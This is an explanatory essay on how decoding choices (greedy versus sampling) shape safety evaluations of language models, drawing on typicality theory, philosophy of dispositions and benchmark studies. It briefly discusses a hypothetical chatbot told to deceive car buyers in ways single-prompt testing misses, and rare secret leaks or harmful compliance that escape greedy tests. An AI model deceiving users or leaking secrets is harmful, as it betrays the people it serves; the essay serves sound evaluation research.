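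Mudireddy and colleagues used GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to generate texts of up to 10,240 tokens. In the runs they show, surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy, even when the text became ungrammatical or repetitive. For Llama, however, excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had a surprisal several standard deviations below the average entropy, evidently because the model had memorised them. Mudireddy and colleagues call such texts "over-typical" and estimate that a random sample would depart from the *Alice* excerpt after about 100 tokens, even though the model gives each correct next token a probability of about 99%.

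The new theorem is weaker than the one for coins because typical outputs don't need to have similar probabilities. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) therefore calls it an "un-equipartition property".

This definition of typicality also doesn't reliably exclude greedy outputs. Suppose greedy decoding enters a loop in which the next token always has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01. The surprisal is about 0.01 bits per token and the entropy is about 0.08. These differ by less than ε = 0.1, so the loop counts as typical, though a sampler would leave it after about a hundred tokens on average. Nearly all long samples are typical by this definition, but sampling may almost never produce some typical outputs.

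The theorem is about infinitely long outputs, but real replies end. Yang and colleagues treat a finished reply as if the model kept writing end tokens with probability 1. These added tokens have zero surprisal and zero entropy, so both averages go to zero and the theorem becomes trivially true. For a real reply, it matters how quickly the gap between the averages closes before the end. When Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the surprisal per token dropped sharply within the first ten tokens, and the gap disappeared as outputs got longer. But small gaps per token can still add up. A gap of 0.1 bits per token over 200 tokens is 20 bits, which changes the reply's probability by a factor of about a million.

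### Treating each reply as one toss

There is a simpler way to meet the original conditions, which is to count whole replies instead of tokens. If you sample N replies to one prompt, they are independent draws from the same distribution, however complicated the dependence between tokens within each reply. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, apply the equipartition property to collections of whole texts in this way. The average surprisal of the N replies approaches the entropy of the output distribution:

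chance of missing the entropy by ε or more ≤ V / (N × ε²)

Here V is the variance of a single reply's surprisal. The result requires V and the entropy to be finite. Tan and colleagues prove that both are finite for every language model built on the transformer, the standard architecture.

In safety testing, sampling a hundred replies is much like tossing the coin a hundred times. A hundred greedy runs are like a string of a hundred heads, because each run returns the same reply. Someone who estimated the coin's bias from that string would conclude that it always lands heads, and a tester who relied on repeated greedy decoding could make the same mistake in the borderline-request example.

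### Locally typical sampling

Meister and colleagues acknowledge that plain sampling already draws from the typical set where that set exists, and that people often find the resulting text incoherent. They think the reason may be that the model imperfectly copies human language. Their method for producing typical text therefore sets a stricter condition on each token, based on research suggesting that people avoid words with very high or very low surprisal in their context.

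Locally typical sampling works as follows:

1. Compute the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. Rank the tokens by how close their surprisal is to that entropy.
3. Keep tokens from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold τ.
4. Rescale the probabilities of those tokens and draw one.

A text is locally typical if every token's surprisal is within ε of the entropy at that step. Ordinary typicality requires only the average to be close, so a very predictable token can balance a surprising one. Meister and colleagues prove that for independent, identically distributed symbols, the locally typical strings are a subset of the typical ones. In general, though, the two sets are not strongly related.

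The coin shows how much typicality and local typicality can differ. The surprisal of heads is 0.40 bits from the entropy, and that of tails is 1.60 bits from it. With ε = 0.5, the typical set contains every string with more than 55 heads, but the only locally typical string is all heads. Locally typical sampling with any τ up to 0.8 would therefore produce heads every time, as greedy decoding would. So the method does not always avoid the mode, although Aboulalaâ writes that it does so deliberately. Meister and colleagues themselves note that it can keep only high-probability words when the entropy is low.

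Locally typical sampling can also change what a model does. In the borderline-request example, the first tokens had probabilities of 0.30 for "I" (a refusal), 0.25 for "Could" (a clarifying question) and 0.15 for each of three compliant openings. The entropy is 2.25 bits. The method ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy, so "Could" (2.00 bits) comes first, then the compliant openings (2.74 bits), then "I" (1.74 bits). With τ = 0.2, the model would always ask the question. With τ = 0.6, it would comply 64% of the time and never refuse, even though "I" is the most probable first token. An evaluator who wants to know the model's ordinary refusal rate should therefore use plain sampling or the settings users get instead.

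Meister and colleagues designed locally typical sampling to improve generated text, and its text is about as good as that of the alternatives. In their study, people rated stories from a version of GPT-2 on a scale from 1 to 5. At their better settings, locally typical sampling averaged 4.15 and top-p sampling 4.13, each with a standard error of 0.02. The stories from locally typical sampling were less repetitive than those from top-k sampling and about as repetitive as those from top-p sampling with p = 0.95. For news summaries, locally typical sampling scored 4.32 and beam search 4.35.

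Evidence is mixed on whether human writing is typical for a model. Meister and colleagues trained models further on text similar to the human writing they tested, and found that the gap between surprisal and entropy centred near zero for human-written words. But when Mudireddy and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on an article from *Harper's Magazine*, the article's surprisal was several standard deviations above the average entropy. They computed entropy from only about 100 tokens at each step, which probably exaggerates the gap.

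### Harmful and rare outputs

Typicality depends only on probabilities, so an evaluator can't use it to tell whether a reply is harmful. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 70% of the time and answers it 30% of the time, and both kinds of reply have a surprisal of 2 bits per token, equal to the entropy along them. All of these replies are typical, so a single sample is practically certain to be typical but still has a 30% chance of being harmful.

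Tan and colleagues' mathematics makes the same point about quality. They consider a model trained on human preferences, with a reward model that scores replies by how much people would like them. If that training works ideally, then:

log q(reply) = log p(reply) + reward(reply)/β − a constant

After a model is trained to earn higher rewards, two replies can be equally probable but have very different rewards if the better reply was less probable before that training. In an experiment with Llama 2 models, Tan and colleagues compared collections of texts generated with different decoding methods and temperatures. Collections with a higher average reward had a lower average log-probability under the original model, with a correlation of −0.93.

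A typical set can contain nearly all the probability and still leave out important behavior. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one reply out of 10,000. A typical set with 99% of the probability excludes 1%, which is 100 times the total probability of the dangerous replies. The set could therefore contain none of them, even though a million queries would produce about 100.

Rare replies can still be inside the typical set, however. Suppose a dangerous behaviour begins with one token that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the rest of the reply has exactly the surprisal that its entropy predicts. The unusual token adds about 13 bits of surprisal. In a 100-token reply, this is 0.13 bits per token, enough to put the reply outside a typical set with ε = 0.1. In a 1,000-token reply, it is only 0.013 bits per token, so the reply is typical even though the behaviour is just as rare and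 dangerous.

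## Which feature of the output distribution counts as a disposition?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without ever showing it. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks. Similarly, a model could be disposed to comply with a dangerous request that nobody has sent yet, and safety tests are meant to detect such dispositions before users do. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes it true that something has a disposition, and which part of the output distribution an evaluator should examine depends on the theory.

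### Would the glass break?

The usual starting point is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) calls the simple conditional analysis:

an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case

On this account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. A greedy safety test applies this account almost literally. The evaluator supplies a prompt as the condition and records whether the model shows the behaviour.

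The analysis has well-known counterexamples. If you wrap a fragile glass in packing material, it won't break when someone strikes it, but most people would say it is still fragile. The packing masks the glass's disposition to break. Similarly, a filter that blocks a model's harmful replies before they reach the user masks the model's disposition to produce them.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. If anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it sturdy. The glass wouldn't break if struck, although it is exactly like the other fragile glasses from the same production line. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. A company would play the same role as the sorcerer if it switched to a safer model whenever a dangerous request arrived.

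Something can also behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it might break when struck because someone who hates the distinctive noise it makes rushes over and tears it apart. Similarly, printing an insult because the user asked it to copy a text doesn't make a model disposed to insult people.

One repair is to describe the condition more exactly, for example as a fall from one metre onto a surface of a certain hardness. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that this doesn't work either. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. If the condition describes exactly that fall, the block counts as fragile. Likewise, a model that resists every harmful request except one oddly worded one would count as disposed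 to comply with harmful requests if the condition described that one. Manley and Wasserman also point out that one glass can be more fragile than another, which a conditional can't capture because it is only true or false.

### A suitable proportion of cases

Under their own proposal, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in "some suitable proportion" of the specific ways C could come about. The concrete block would break in very few of the possible falls and an ordinary glass in many, so only the glass is fragile. One object is more fragile than another if it would break in more of the possible falls.

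Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, accepts the basic idea but raises a problem about chance. Suppose an object has a 99% chance of breaking in any fall. Strictly speaking, there is no fall in which it *would* break, because in each one it might not. Counting the falls in which it would break therefore gives zero, and an obviously fragile object is classed as not fragile. Vetter's solution is to describe each case completely, including how the chance event turns out, and then count the cases in which the object breaks.

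This solution is easy to picture for a language model. Computers usually make random draws with a generator that starts from a number called a seed. The same prompt, settings and seed give the same reply, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A complete case is then a prompt and a seed, and the behaviour rate is the share of seeds that lead to the behaviour.

Manley and Wasserman had considered asking instead whether the object would *probably* break in each fall. Vetter objects that this needs two thresholds, one for how probable the breaking must be and another for how many falls must reach that probability. Greedy refusal scores similarly work in two steps, turning each prompt into a yes or no and then counting prompts.

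The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out more generally that it is very hard to say what a proportion of infinitely many possible cases would be, especially if some cases should count for more than others. This problem doesn't arise for a single prompt, because a language model computes a probability for every reply. It remains across prompts, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to ask for something dangerous, or an agreed weight for each.

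It is also unclear what proportion is "suitable". Vetter discusses Manley and Wasserman's example of Fred, who counts as disposed to become violent in the evening because he would do so on about a third of evenings. A typical fragile object might break in 70% of the falls it could have, but in less than 1% of all the situations it could be in, since in most of those it is sitting safely in a cupboard. It still counts as fragile because sturdier objects would break in even fewer. Vetter prefers to leave out the triggering condition, which makes fragility something like a non-negligible possibility of breaking.

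The same ambiguity affects a model that leaks a secret in one reply out of 10,000. It might leak at that rate whatever the prompt, or it might leak only on one prompt in a thousand, in one out of ten replies to that prompt. The overall rate is the same, but the second model is much more dangerous if an attacker is looking for the secret. A rate therefore means little unless the evaluator says which prompts it covers.

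### Chance as a disposition

Some philosophers think a probability can itself be a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces the idea to Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", a property much like a person's habit. A fair die's would-be for landing on a 3 or a 6 is one third. Karl Popper developed the idea into the propensity theory of probability in the 1950s.

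On this view, a die that lands on a 3 or a 6 half the time has a different disposition from a fair die, even if both show a 6 on the next throw. A single throw is a poor way to tell which die you have. The encyclopedia makes the same point about a coin tossed exactly once, which comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias.

Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, notes that an experiment with a propensity to produce an outcome still produces it only with a certain probability, so defining probability in terms of propensities presupposes the concept of probability. This is a serious objection to a theory of what probability means, but it matters little here because the network computes its token probabilities by ordinary arithmetic. An evaluator can therefore call the resulting behaviour rates dispositions without using dispositions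 to define those rates.

### Four readings and three models

These theories suggest different readings of the claim that a model is disposed to do X for a given prompt:

- **Mode reading:** the model's single most probable output shows X.
- **Typical reading:** X is the model's most common behaviour.
- **Rate reading:** the model does X at some stated rate.
- **Possibility reading:** the model can do X at all.

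Three imaginary models show how much the choice of feature matters. One refuses a harmful request 55% of the time and complies otherwise. Another leaks a secret in one reply out of 10,000. The third model's most probable reply is empty, but it gives that reply only about once in 9,000 replies, as LLaMA-7B typically does when its mode is empty.

| Reading | 55% refusals | Rare leak | Empty mode |
|---|---|---|---|
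| Mode | depends on the wordings | depends on the wordings | disposed to say nothing |
| Typical | disposed to refuse | not disposed to leak | not disposed to say nothing |
| Rate | refuses at 55%, complies at 45% | leaks at 0.01% | says nothing at about 0.01% |
| Possibility | disposed to refuse and to comply | disposed to leak | disposed to say nothing |

The mode reading does badly on all three because the mode depends on how many wordings a behaviour has, as in the borderline-request example. If the model's refusals are spread evenly over 500 wordings, a single compliant answer with a probability of 0.2% could be the mode, and the model would count as disposed to comply. If the model instead used one standard wording for every refusal, it would count as disposed to refuse, even though users would get refusals exactly as often as before.

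For the same reason, a leaked password may or may not be the mode. A bare password could be a low-entropy distractor, and therefore the mode for an open-ended prompt, but a password that appears in thousands of different sentences could not, because its probability is split among them. It also seems plainly wrong to describe a model as disposed to say nothing when it answers 8,999 times out of 9,000, even if the empty output is its mode.

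The typical reading handles the empty mode well, but it discards too much information. It treats a model that refuses the harmful request 55% of the time the same as one that refuses it 99.9% of the time. If a thousand people send the request, the first model helps about 450 of them and the second helps about one. The typical reading also leaves out the leak.

The possibility reading counts the leak as a disposition, but it also counts every other possible output. The standard final step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so any text can occur under plain sampling. Even a model that has never seen the secret could print it by luck. If the secret is 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance is roughly 1 in 10^94. To separate that model from one that leaks in one reply out of 10,000, we have to set a minimum probability for a behaviour to count, which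 turns the possibility reading into a rate with a threshold. Vetter's word "non-negligible" also implies a threshold.

That leaves the rate reading, which describes all three models correctly but doesn't settle whether any of them "has" the disposition. The leak and the empty reply occur at almost the same rate, but a safety evaluator would worry only about the leak. A hundred empty replies in a million are a nuisance, since people can just ask again, but a hundred leaks could be a disaster. So the threshold for having the disposition should depend on how much harm each occurrence does and how often people will use the model. This at least partly answers Vetter's question of what a "suitable" proportion is suitable for. A safety evaluator doesn't need an answer that also covers glasses and loquacious people, though philosophers may want one.

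### Is sampling only noise?

Someone who prefers greedy decoding could object that rates describe the wrong thing. The argument would go like this:

1. The disposition we want to test belongs to the model, and the decoder is a separate piece of software.
2. For a given prompt, the model always computes the same probabilities, so all the randomness comes from the decoder.
3. If two sampled replies to the same prompt differ, the decoder is therefore responsible for the difference.
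4. Greedy decoding removes the randomness.
5. The greedy output therefore shows the model's own choice.

The decoder supplies the randomness but doesn't determine how often each behaviour occurs. Suppose you run two models with the same decoder and the same seeds, and one refuses 55% of the time and the other 99%. The difference must come from the probabilities that the models computed.

Greedy decoding is one way of choosing a token from the model's next-token probabilities, and nothing in how the model computes them requires choosing the most probable one. Greedy decoding removes randomness by treating a probability of 0.55 as 1 and a probability of 0.45 as 0, which discards much of what the model computed.

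It is also unclear what the model's "own choice" would be. In the example of the borderline request, the greedy output was a refusal, the mode was a clarifying question, and the most common behaviour was compliance. Even if the model had a single choice apart from the randomness of sampling, the argument gives no reason to identify that choice with the text built from the most likely token at each step.

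Training gives a further reason to take the probabilities seriously. A model trained only to predict text learns to match how often different continuations occur, so a probability of 0.45 is part of what it has learned. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, which commonly samples replies from the model, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The aim is a high average score:

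expected score = sum of P(reply) × score(reply) over all replies

If a refusal scores 1 and compliance scores 0, a model that refuses 55% of the time has an expected score of 0.55, and one that refuses 99% of the time has 0.99. Reinforcement learning pushes the model from the lower rate towards the higher one. A greedy test could show a refusal at both stages, in which case its results would not reflect the improvement.

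The argument is partly right. A single sample from the 55% model is little better than a coin toss, so two evaluators who each draw one reply could easily reach opposite verdicts. Greedy decoding would make them agree. But if each drew a hundred samples, they would also come close to agreeing, and they would be estimating the model's actual refusal rate.

A more modest version of the argument seems harder to dismiss. Some very improbable tokens are probably artifacts of imperfect training, like those Holtzman and colleagues blamed for turning long GPT-2 samples into nonsense. An evaluator might reasonably say that these tokens don't reflect anything the model has learned to do. But that can't explain away a compliance rate of 45%. And if such a token leads to a leaked password, the leak matters just as much to the password's owner, whatever the reason the model gave the token a small probability.

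### Do the weights have the disposition, or the whole system?

The argument for greedy decoding starts from the premise that a disposition belongs to the model alone, meaning its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Lewis would probably have agreed, since he holds that two things that are exactly alike internally and subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. This is why he says the sorcerer's glass is fragile. On his principle, if two servers run identical weights, their models have the same dispositions, even if one server decodes greedily and the other samples.

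Other philosophers disagree. According to the encyclopedia's entry on dispositions, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen think the wrapped glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Sydney Shoemaker gives the example of his front-door key, which would stop being disposed to open his door if someone changed the lock, even though the key itself would stay the same. One can reply that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, but Jennifer McKitrick argues that many dispositions, such as vulnerability and visibility, do depend on surroundings.

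Popper similarly held that a propensity doesn't belong to an object independently of its circumstances, and compared it to a force, which is a relation between things (Suppes, 1974, *Popper's Analysis of Probability in Quantum Mechanics*).

The decoder's settings can make an enormous difference. Suppose that the leak depends on a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that nearly all the remaining probability is on one alternative, and that the model always leaks once it has written the token. Running the same weights with different settings gives these results:

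| Decoding method | Leak rate |
|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | about 1 in 100 |
| Temperature 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Temperature 0.5 | about 1 in 100 million |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | never |
| Greedy decoding | never |

Top-p sampling and greedy decoding work like packing material here. They stop the leak from happening without changing anything in the weights.

We don't have to settle the philosophers' dispute about where the disposition is located. The weights determine a rate for every combination of prompt and settings, and the full set of rates belongs to the weights as a shape belongs to a key. A deployed system uses particular settings and a particular system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so it has only some of those rates. Lewis allows something similar for dispositions that come in pairs. He and a yellow disc are disposed to produce a sensation of yellow in him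 when they meet, and in the simple case he thinks it doesn't matter whether we credit the disposition to him, to the disc or to the two together.

Which feature an evaluator should measure depends on who controls the settings. If a company runs a chat product with fixed settings, its users will encounter each behavior at the rate it occurs under those settings. If the company publishes the weights or lets customers choose the temperature, users can change the settings, so the evaluator also needs to know what happens under other ones. A greedy test measures a real disposition of the weights combined with a greedy decoder. The result becomes misleading when someone reports it as a fact about the weights in general or about a product that samples.

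### A model with many possible characters

So far, a behaviour rate could be just a number attached to a prompt. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest where the variation comes from. They discuss base models, whose training text includes novels, interviews and screenplays, and so contains many different characters. When a prompt introduces a helpful assistant, the model continues the text as such a character might speak.

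Many characters fit any given prompt, and Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model maintains a "superposition" of them instead of committing to one in advance. By this they mean a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far. Each new piece of text makes some of these characters more likely and others less likely.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object and a person tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot just produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the person gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the person then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had chosen the object at the start. Shanahan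 and colleagues note that a chatbot could get around this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. By the same logic, a model that reasons in writing before it answers might commit to an answer during the reasoning, and an evaluator would have to regenerate the reasoning as well as the answer to see the alternatives.

*Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) gives a simpler version of the idea, roughly that each run picks one character at random. Shanahan and colleagues' claim is subtler, because even a complete reply usually leaves several characters possible, just as a few answers in 20 questions leave several objects possible.

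The difference matters once a conversation has more than one turn. Suppose the model's behaviour is equivalent to a mixture of two characters. A cautious one, with a weight of 60%, refuses harmful requests 90% of the time. An easygoing one, with a weight of 40%, refuses them 2.5% of the time. The overall refusal rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 55%.

After one refusal, the weight of the cautious character rises to 98%, and the model will refuse a second harmful request of the same kind about 88% of the time. After one compliant reply, which 45% of users get, the cautious character's weight falls to 13%, and the refusal rate for the second request drops to about 14%. An evaluator who continues the conversation from a greedy refusal would see only the first case, and the model would look reliably cautious.

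This example doesn't require the network to contain anything like two separate characters, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents characters internally. A single undecided character would give the same 55% on the first request, so we can't tell from first replies alone which description is better, but the measured rate is equally valid under both.

Shanahan and colleagues also use the variation between samples to distinguish kinds of falsehood. If a model is making something up, regenerating its reply many times should produce claims with very different meanings. If it has learned something false, for example because its training data are out of date, it should make the same false claim nearly every time. Greedy decoding can't reveal this difference, because it would repeat the same claim whether the model had invented it or learned it.

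However, more samples of the same prompt won't necessarily expose a deceptive character. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot instructed to cheat car buyers. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The chatbot would lie to each about whatever that buyer doesn't know. It might tell the same lie in every sample, so an evaluator could measure the rate for a single prompt accurately and still miss the pattern. To find it, the evaluator would have to play both buyers and compare the answers.

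If this picture is right, it also undermines the idea that greedy decoding reveals what the model would produce without interference. Shanahan and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of a base model. They use "simulator" for what produces the characters, which is the model combined with sampling and a user interface, so sampling is part of the simulator rather than interference with it. A greedy reply would come from whichever characters favour the most probable tokens, and these may not be the characters users meet most often.

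But most people use models that have had extensive further training, and Shanahan and colleagues say its effect on their picture is unclear. They think the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. If further training puts nearly all the probability on one character that behaves consistently, a greedy reply could be a good guide to that character's behaviour.

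## Does further training make the greedy output more representative?

Further training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict good responses to sample requests. Reinforcement learning or another kind of preference training usually follows. Both steps can concentrate the output distribution on fewer kinds of reply, which would make greedy and sampled replies more similar.

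Tan and colleagues' formula for ideal preference training shows how further training could make the greedy output more representative. Training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the borderline-request example, the model refused 30% of the time, asked a question 25% of the time and complied 45% of the time. Suppose refusals get a reward of 1, all other replies get 0, and β is 0.25. Training then multiplies each refusal's probability by about 55, and the refusal rate after rescaling is 96%. The greedy output is still a refusal, but it is now representative. If compliance had received the reward of 1 instead, the model would comply 98% of the time and the greedy output would be compliant.

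Training like this can determine what a model does without concentrating probability on one wording. All refusals earn the same reward, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same, and the most likely refusal has a probability of only 29%.

Yang and colleagues measured the concentration in real models with a "branching factor", which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. They calculated it as 2 to the power of the average entropy per token in bits. The chat versions of Llama models typically had branching factors two to five times smaller than the base versions, and the difference could be tenfold at the start of a reply, from 12 to 1.2. In one series of models, instruction tuning cut the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then cut it only to 2.17. But in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, preference training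 had the larger effect.

Much of the narrowing may come from the first few words. Yang and colleagues had a base model, Llama-3-70B, write replies, but took one word from a smaller chat model whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of the borrowed words came early, and the branching factor then dropped. Yang and colleagues suggest that further training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model already had a narrow range of continuations.

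A model with a small branching factor can still have a great many plausible replies. At 1.2 plausible tokens per step, a 200-token reply has the same entropy as a choice among about 7 × 10^15 equally likely texts. The greedy reply represents such a model well only if most of its plausible replies show the same behavior.

### Greedy scores are usually higher

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling in GPT-4-Turbo and six smaller open models, all already trained to follow instructions. For each question they generated one greedy answer and 16 to 128 samples, at temperature 1 and without removing any tokens. The table gives the greedy score followed by the average sampled score for three of the models.

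| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| MixEval (short answers) | 89.2 / 88.8 | 74.6 / 72.5 | 76.2 / 76.2 |
| Arena-Hard (hard technical requests) | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
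| AlpacaEval 2 (easier open-ended requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling in 32 of 42 comparisons across all seven models and these six benchmarks. AlpacaEval was the main exception. The decoding method could also change which model scored higher. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B narrowly beat Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding but lost to it with sampling.

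Llama-3-8B's greedy programs passed the tests nearly twice as often as its sampled ones. This supports using greedy decoding to get the best answer, but it also means the greedy score overstates how well the model usually performs. The likely reason for the gap is that sampling occasionally picks an unlikely token, and one wrong token can break a whole program. Avoiding such tokens also gave the most probable story in an earlier example its perfect spelling. Top-p sampling at the usual settings would remove some of them, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary users.

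GPT-4-Turbo had small gaps between greedy and sampled scores on most of the benchmarks, but model size alone didn't explain how much scores varied. When Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2 on GSM8K, greedy decoding beat sampling by 17 points for the smallest model, 27 for the middle one and 12 for the largest.

One GSM8K problem shows how unrepresentative a greedy answer can be. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and the model must work out how many he can miss before the cost per class exceeds $10. The answer is four, because he has to attend six. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was four, but 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. The greedy reasoning was wrong too. It divided $60 by ten classes to get $6 per class, then subtracted 6 from ten. Song and colleagues present this example as a success for greedy decoding, but the correct answer gives a false impression of both how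 often the model solves the problem and whether it understands it.

### Does a steadier score mean steadier answers?

Song and colleagues also compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with versions that had received additional preference training. The sampled scores of those versions varied less from run to run on AlpacaEval, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, so the comparison measures only the effect of the additional training.

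A benchmark score can be steady even if the individual answers aren't. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, nobody can predict whether it will get a particular question right, but its total score will have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points because the lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out. A lower standard deviation is therefore weak evidence that greedy and sampled answers agree question by question.

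Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that further training makes models less sensitive to decoding settings. They tested models on science and mathematics questions, both at temperature 0.6 with p = 0.9 and with plain sampling at temperature 1. At the higher temperature, the base model Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% correct to 63.5%, while its instruction-tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Yang and colleagues describe the typical drop for models with further training as under 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, a relative drop of about 20%. Their lowest temperature was 0.6, so these results don't include the greedy output.

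### Fewer kinds of answer, or more in each one?

Researchers have often reported that alignment training makes a model's replies less diverse. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the apparent loss is harmless, because the trained model stops giving useless replies and puts into one reply what the base model would have spread over several.

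Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. They sampled five replies to each question and measured the word overlap between pairs of replies, meaning the share of the pair's distinct words that appeared in both. Overlap rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model on the controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones.

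The chat model's replies were also about eleven times as long on the controversial questions. Longer replies may overlap more just because they contain more of the common words. But length can't fully explain the overlap, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to the same questions were a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and overlapped even more, at 0.45.

To find out what the chat model had dropped, Lake and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how helpful each base-model reply was and how much of it the chat model's reply covered. The replies with the most uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, so by GPT-4's ratings, the chat model had mostly dropped things that users wouldn't miss.

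They also sorted the replies to the controversial questions by stance. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, and its stance often changed between samples. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and did so consistently. If a base model answers yes in half its replies and no in the other half, its greedy reply shows only one of those stances. If training replaces both kinds of reply with a discussion of both sides, the greedy reply shows the same stance as the samples.

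This is the strongest argument for greedy testing after further training. It holds for questions where one reply can contain several views, but not for choices that exclude each other. A model can't both refuse and fully comply in the same reply, so if it still does each some of the time, the greedy output can't show both.

### How alike are a model's repeated answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each model 100 open-ended questions and sampled 50 answers to each. To compare the answers, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and answers to unrelated questions typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. At temperature 1 with p = 0.9, one model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Even at temperature 2, with a different method for removing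 unlikely tokens, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't show that two answers say the same thing, so these figures don't establish that the models are almost deterministic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to the comparison with unrelated questions, because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic, a format and many words. Using Jiang and colleagues' own data, they compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains.

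Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the high similarity with 15 newer models, whose answers had an average similarity of 0.805. They then had a language model label the content of each answer. When the 15 models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. A greedy answer about a river would correctly show the most common idea, but it would leave out others, such as pickpockets, sculptors and glaciers.

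However, time was one of the least varied topics. When Schaeffer and colleagues pooled the answers from all the models, each topic's most common idea accounted for an average of 39% of answers across twelve topics, and another 20% were too hard to classify. A single model could be more repetitive than these pooled figures suggest. Rewording the request, for instance to ask for a poet's startling imagery, reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. A model that nearly always gives one kind of answer to a prompt may therefore be much less predictable when a user words the request differently.

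Neither study used greedy decoding. Similarity is also a poor measure of safety, because two replies to a dangerous request could share most of their text and differ only in whether they include the crucial step.

### Reasoning models loop at low temperatures

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often advise against running them at low temperatures. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* says that earlier models often benefited from adjusting the temperature, but it strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Developers of open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B give similar advice. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), providers usually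 suggest temperatures from 0.6 to 1.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Looping became much rarer as the temperature rose. A greedy test of the smaller model would therefore mostly record failures that users would seldom see at the recommended settings.

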